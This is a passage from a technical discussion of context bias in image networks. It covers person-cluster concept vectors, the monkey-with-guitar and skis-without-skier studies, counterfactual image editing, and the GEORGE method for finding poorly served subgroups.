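Individual LoCEs changed much more with the background than Net2Vec vectors did, so images of surfers could be clustering by the sea rather than by the surfers. To test this, Mikriukov and colleagues propose pasting one person onto many random backgrounds and fitting a single vector to all the resulting pictures. They would also move the person around the frame, so that position couldn't explain the result.

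In the earlier example with channels for limbs, water and snow, the surfer's LoCE was (1, −1, 0) and the skier's was (1, 0, −1). Suppose a researcher pastes both people onto the same backgrounds, half of them sea and half snow. The activations on the two people were already identical, so both fits now give the same vector, with equal negative weights for water and snow, and the distance between them falls from √2 to 0. If the surfer also activates a crouching channel and the skier doesn't, the vectors still differ, but only because of the people.

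Each person should be shown against the same backgrounds. If each person gets a few random ones, one may get more sea scenes than another, which brings back some of the difference in setting that the change was meant to remove.

Mikriukov and colleagues expect such vectors to lose contextual information that helps with image search, and to reveal "improved or different" subgroups. If surfers and skiers still formed separate clusters, the likely reason would be pose, clothing or another feature of the person. If they merged, their surroundings had probably kept them apart, though those surroundings would include the missing boards and skis. A researcher could paste each person with and without the equipment to separate its effect from that of the scene.

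### Monkeys with guitars and skis without skiers

To show that a prediction depends on context, researchers have to change the picture and see whether the network's answer changes. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) added objects to a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. When they added a guitar in front of the monkey, a deep network mistook the monkey for a human and the guitar for a bird. The network also mistook the monkey for a human when they added a bicycle or a motorbike, and it mistook the bicycle's handle for a bird.

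Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's training data probably included images of people with instruments and of birds in the jungle, but none of a monkey with a guitar. This fits ImageNet, where people often appear in pictures of musical instruments. The examples also suggest that the guitar affected the label for the monkey and the jungle affected the label for the guitar.

But the guitar also covers part of the monkey. If it hides features that distinguish a monkey from a human, such as fur on the chest, the network might make the same mistake with any object in that place. A fair comparison would cover the same pixels with a grey patch or a log. If the network labelled the monkey as human only with the guitar, the mistake would come from the guitar itself rather than from what it hides. Three pictures are also too few to show how often the mistake occurs.

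Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, studied ordinary photographs in which an object appears without its usual companion. In COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. To measure how much a classifier's score for category b depends on a companion z, they calculate

bias(b, z) = (mean score for b in pictures with both b and z) / (mean score for b in pictures with b but not z)

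If the average score for skis is 0.8 in pictures with a person and 0.4 in pictures without one, the bias is 2. This ratio measures how much recognizing skis depends on a person being present. For surfers and skiers, the question is how much recognizing the person depends on the equipment, so the ratio would have to compare scores for "person" in pictures with and without skis. That ratio is probably closer to 1, because people appear with so many different things that no single one is a reliable clue.

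This ratio compares different pictures, unlike the guitar experiment. Skis without a skier may be standing in a rack or lying half-buried in snow, so they could be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the missing person. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without people appear from a wider range of viewpoints. The small samples also make the ratio uncertain. If the scores for the 29 pictures had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 0.4 would have a standard error of 0.06, and the bias could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 2.8.

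Their remedy splits the network's last vector into two random halves. When skis appear with a person, training uses both halves as usual. When skis appear alone, training replaces one half with its recent average and updates only the weights for the other half, so those weights have to learn what skis look like without a skier. Because pictures of skis alone are rare, training also multiplies their loss by the square root of the ratio of pictures with a person to pictures without one, which is √(2,209/29), or about 8.7.

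Singh and colleagues report large gains in recognizing objects and attributes that appear without their usual companions. The gain for animal attributes did not replicate well in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021). Over 16 pairs of attributes, such as "white" with "ground", average precision without the companion rose from 21.0 to 22.6 in the original results but fell from 21.1 to 20.8 in the replication.

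The repeat did confirm the size of the problem. Over the same 16 pairs, the ordinary classifier's average precision was 68.5 when the companion was present and 21.1 when it was absent. Part of this gap may come from the measure, because average precision tends to be lower when there are fewer right answers to find.

### Editing a person's pose, clothing or setting

Image generators can now alter a photograph of a person, for example by replacing a wetsuit with a business suit, but they sometimes change more than the user asked for. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text prompts often don't control edits precisely enough for reasoning about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Klotz and colleagues had this problem with their edited COCO photographs, many of which passed an automatic check but failed a human one.

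*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a stricter automatic check. It was designed for testing vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, but it would work for detectors too. An editor such as FLUX.2 or Gemini Image makes a change, such as replacing seagulls with pigeons, and another step outlines the target object. The check compares the colour, edges and local structure of the original and edited pictures, allowing for slight shifts of the whole image. The edit passes only if enough has changed inside the outline and very little outside it.

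How well this would work for people depends on the cue:

| Edit | What should stay the same | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Pose, face, outline and setting | The editor also changes the body's shape or apparent gender |
| Pose | Identity, clothing and setting | A moved arm uncovers background that the editor has to invent |
| Setting | Every pixel on the person | The light on the person no longer matches the scene |

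Clothing is probably the easiest to edit, but the check can't detect whether the editor also changed something else inside the outline. For example, an editor might associate business suits with men and give the surfer a different face along with the suit. Detecting this would require comparing body points and faces before and after the edit, or having reviewers rate them without knowing the edit's purpose.

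The check could reject a perfect edit of a person's pose. When an edit modifies an object, the check uses the object's outline in the original picture, but a raised arm ends up outside that outline. Using the person's old and new outlines together would fix this. It would also let the background change freely in the area the arm has left.

Even an edit that looks perfect can leave traces of the generator, such as smoother skin or slightly different noise, that a network may respond to. A researcher can control for this by using the same editor to replace the wetsuit with another wetsuit. The effect of the business suit is then the detector's score with the suit minus its score with the new wetsuit.

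Changing one cue at a time can also miss an effect that depends on a combination. Suppose a detector gave one person these confidence scores:

| Clothing | At sea | In a car park |
|---|---|---|
| Wetsuit | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Business suit | 0.70 | 0.93 |

This detector has trouble with an unusual combination of clothing and place. The business suit lowers confidence by 0.25 at sea but raises it by 0.01 in the car park. Someone who tested in only one of these places would miss this, and would conclude either that the detector depends on clothing (from the sea results) or that it ignores clothing (from the car park results).

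Klotz and colleagues edited images by removing whole objects. Studying the cues behind the person clusters would require keeping the person in the picture while changing the pose, clothing or setting, and measuring the detector's output.

### Using clusters to find and reduce errors

Average accuracy can hide a group on which a network does badly. If a detector misses 5 per cent of 950 ordinary people and 40 per cent of 50 surfers, it misses only 6.75 per cent overall. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this hidden stratification and proposes GEORGE, a method that uses clusters to find such groups when nobody has labelled them.

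GEORGE begins with a network trained in the usual way. It takes the vectors from the layer before the output, reduces their dimensions with UMAP, and clusters the pictures in each labelled class separately. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. So they also split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary, looked for small groups among them, and used the silhouette score to discard those that seemed spurious. The score is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

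A new network then trains on the same pictures with a different goal. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, while GEORGE minimises

max over clusters g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(i), summed over the pictures i in cluster g

where n_g is the number of pictures in the cluster. Suppose one possible network has a loss of 0.1 on the 95 per cent of pictures in a common group and 0.9 on the other 5 per cent. Another has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.14 and 0.205, so ordinary training prefers the network that does badly on the rare group. The worst-cluster losses are 0.9 and 0.3, so GEORGE prefers the other one.

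Sohoni and colleagues tested this on three collections with known groups, but did not give the method the group labels. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, 95 per cent of them on the matching background. In U-MNIST, the network must separate digits below 5 from the rest, and most of the 8s are missing. CelebA contains faces, which the network classifies as blond or not, and only 6 per cent of the blond faces are male.

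| Collection | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, GEORGE | All pictures, ordinary training | All pictures, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |

Waterbirds is the closest parallel to surfers, because its groups differ in background. The gain there suggests that clusters can reveal when a network depends too much on the setting. The result for CelebA, the only one of the three that shows people, is less impressive. When training used the true group labels instead of clusters, accuracy on the worst group reached 89.3 per cent.

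The clusters explain much of this shortfall. In CelebA, the cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88 per cent of them, but they made up only 14 per cent of the cluster. A researcher naming that cluster from a few pictures would probably not have called it "blond men". Mixing groups also hides errors. Accuracy was 56.7 per cent in the worst cluster but 40.3 per cent in the worst true group. In the surfer example, a cluster of 40 surfers and 160 other people would have a miss rate of 12 per cent, which looks much less serious than 40 per cent.

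The method worked far better on CelebA with vectors from BiT, a network already trained on a very large collection of images. Blond men then made up 93 per cent of their best-matching cluster, and accuracy on the worst group rose to 87.3 per cent. On the other collections, the original networks' own vectors gave better results. Because the CelebA clusters describe how BiT arranges the pictures, their usefulness for finding errors does not prove that the network that made the errors groups people the same way.

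GEORGE can also cluster pictures by the part of the vector that determines the class score. Sohoni and colleagues include this option because groups with different error rates must differ in that part. But clusters formed this way tend to differ in error rates simply because pictures with low scores are grouped together. To test whether pose or clothing affects errors, the clusters should come from information that doesn't include the score.

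Finding a weak group also doesn't guarantee that retraining will help. In a collection of skin lesions, nearly half of the benign pictures contain a brightly coloured patch that makes them easy to recognise. GEORGE separated these pictures from the rest, and in 70 per cent of runs it also found a cluster in which at least 77 per cent of the lesions had needed a biopsy. The network did worse on lesions that needed a biopsy, with an AUC of 0.875 against 0.957 overall. Retraining barely changed the score (0.876), and training with the true labels did no better. These lesions may look more like malignant ones.

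### When a cluster has no effect on errors

Sohoni and colleagues point out that if a network's error rates differ between two groups, the vectors it uses for its decision must differ too. Suppose a network finds 95 per cent of tennis players and 60 per cent of surfers. If a person is equally likely to come from either group, someone who guesses "tennis player" when the network finds the person and "surfer" when it doesn't would be right in ½ × 95 + ½ × 40 = 67.5 per cent of cases. If the vectors of the two groups had the same distribution, no rule based on them could do better than 50 per cent.

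The reverse doesn't hold, because groups can be separate and still have the same errors. In the example with body and sea entries, surfers are perfectly separate from people indoors in both networks, but the network that ignores the sea gives both groups the same person score and therefore makes the same errors on them. The separate clusters for tennis, skiing and surfing are a reason to check a detector's errors on these groups, but they don't show that the errors differ.

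Mikriukov and colleagues similarly expect a network to be more likely to fail on outliers, but they leave it to future work to check whether the outliers match the network's mistakes.

Checking a person detector group by group raises practical problems. Annotators supply the masks, so a researcher can fit a LoCE even to people the detector misses. But a photograph of 12 people gives only one LoCE, and the detector may find nine of them and miss three. The researcher would need either a vector for each person or only photographs of a single person, which would exclude crowds. Failed fits would also have to stay in the count, because small, distant people cause many of them and are probably hard to detect too.

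A detector may miss people doing one activity more often than another only because they appear smaller in the images. Suppose it misses 40 per cent of small figures and 5 per cent of large ones, whatever they are doing. If 80 of 100 surfers are small and 20 of 100 tennis players are, it misses 33 per cent of the surfers and 12 per cent of the tennis players. Comparing people who appear at similar sizes would show that surfing itself has no effect. The overall difference would still matter to anyone who needs to find surfers, but the way to reduce it would be to improve detection of small figures rather than add more pictures of surfing.

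Choosing the worst of many clusters also makes the highest error rate look worse than it is. If 20 clusters of 25 people each all have a true miss rate of 10 per cent, there is about an even chance that at least one will have six or more misses, an apparent rate of 24 per cent or higher. Sohoni and colleagues also warn that spurious clusters make estimates of the worst case too pessimistic and unstable. A simple safeguard is to find the worst cluster in one half of the pictures, assign the other half to the same clusters, and measure that cluster's error rate in the second half.

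### When a context cue is a fault

A network can be right to use the setting as evidence, because people are more common in some places than others. Suppose a blurred upright shape is three times as likely to appear when a person is there as when a post is. If people are four times as common as posts on a ski slope, the odds that the shape is a person are 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. In an empty car park where posts are four times as common as people, the odds are 3 to 4, or 43 per cent.

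Singh and colleagues also argue that context should not simply be removed, because it can help recognition. One of their methods penalised the network for using the same pixels to recognise an object and the companion it usually appears with. This improved recognition of objects on their own, but sometimes made it worse when the companion was present. They therefore aim to recognise skis without a skier while doing no worse on skis with one. A test of a person detector could apply the same standard by reporting errors for surfers at sea as well as for people in places where the training pictures rarely show them.

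Relying on a context cue is a fault when the cue fails in the cases that matter most. Sohoni and colleagues describe a network that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but did much worse on patients without a chest drain. Drains are a common treatment for collapsed lungs, so patients without one may not have been diagnosed yet. The cue raised the network's average score but helped least with the patients who needed a diagnosis. Similarly, a detector that uses surfboards to find people might do well on ordinary beach photographs but miss a swimmer who has lost their board.
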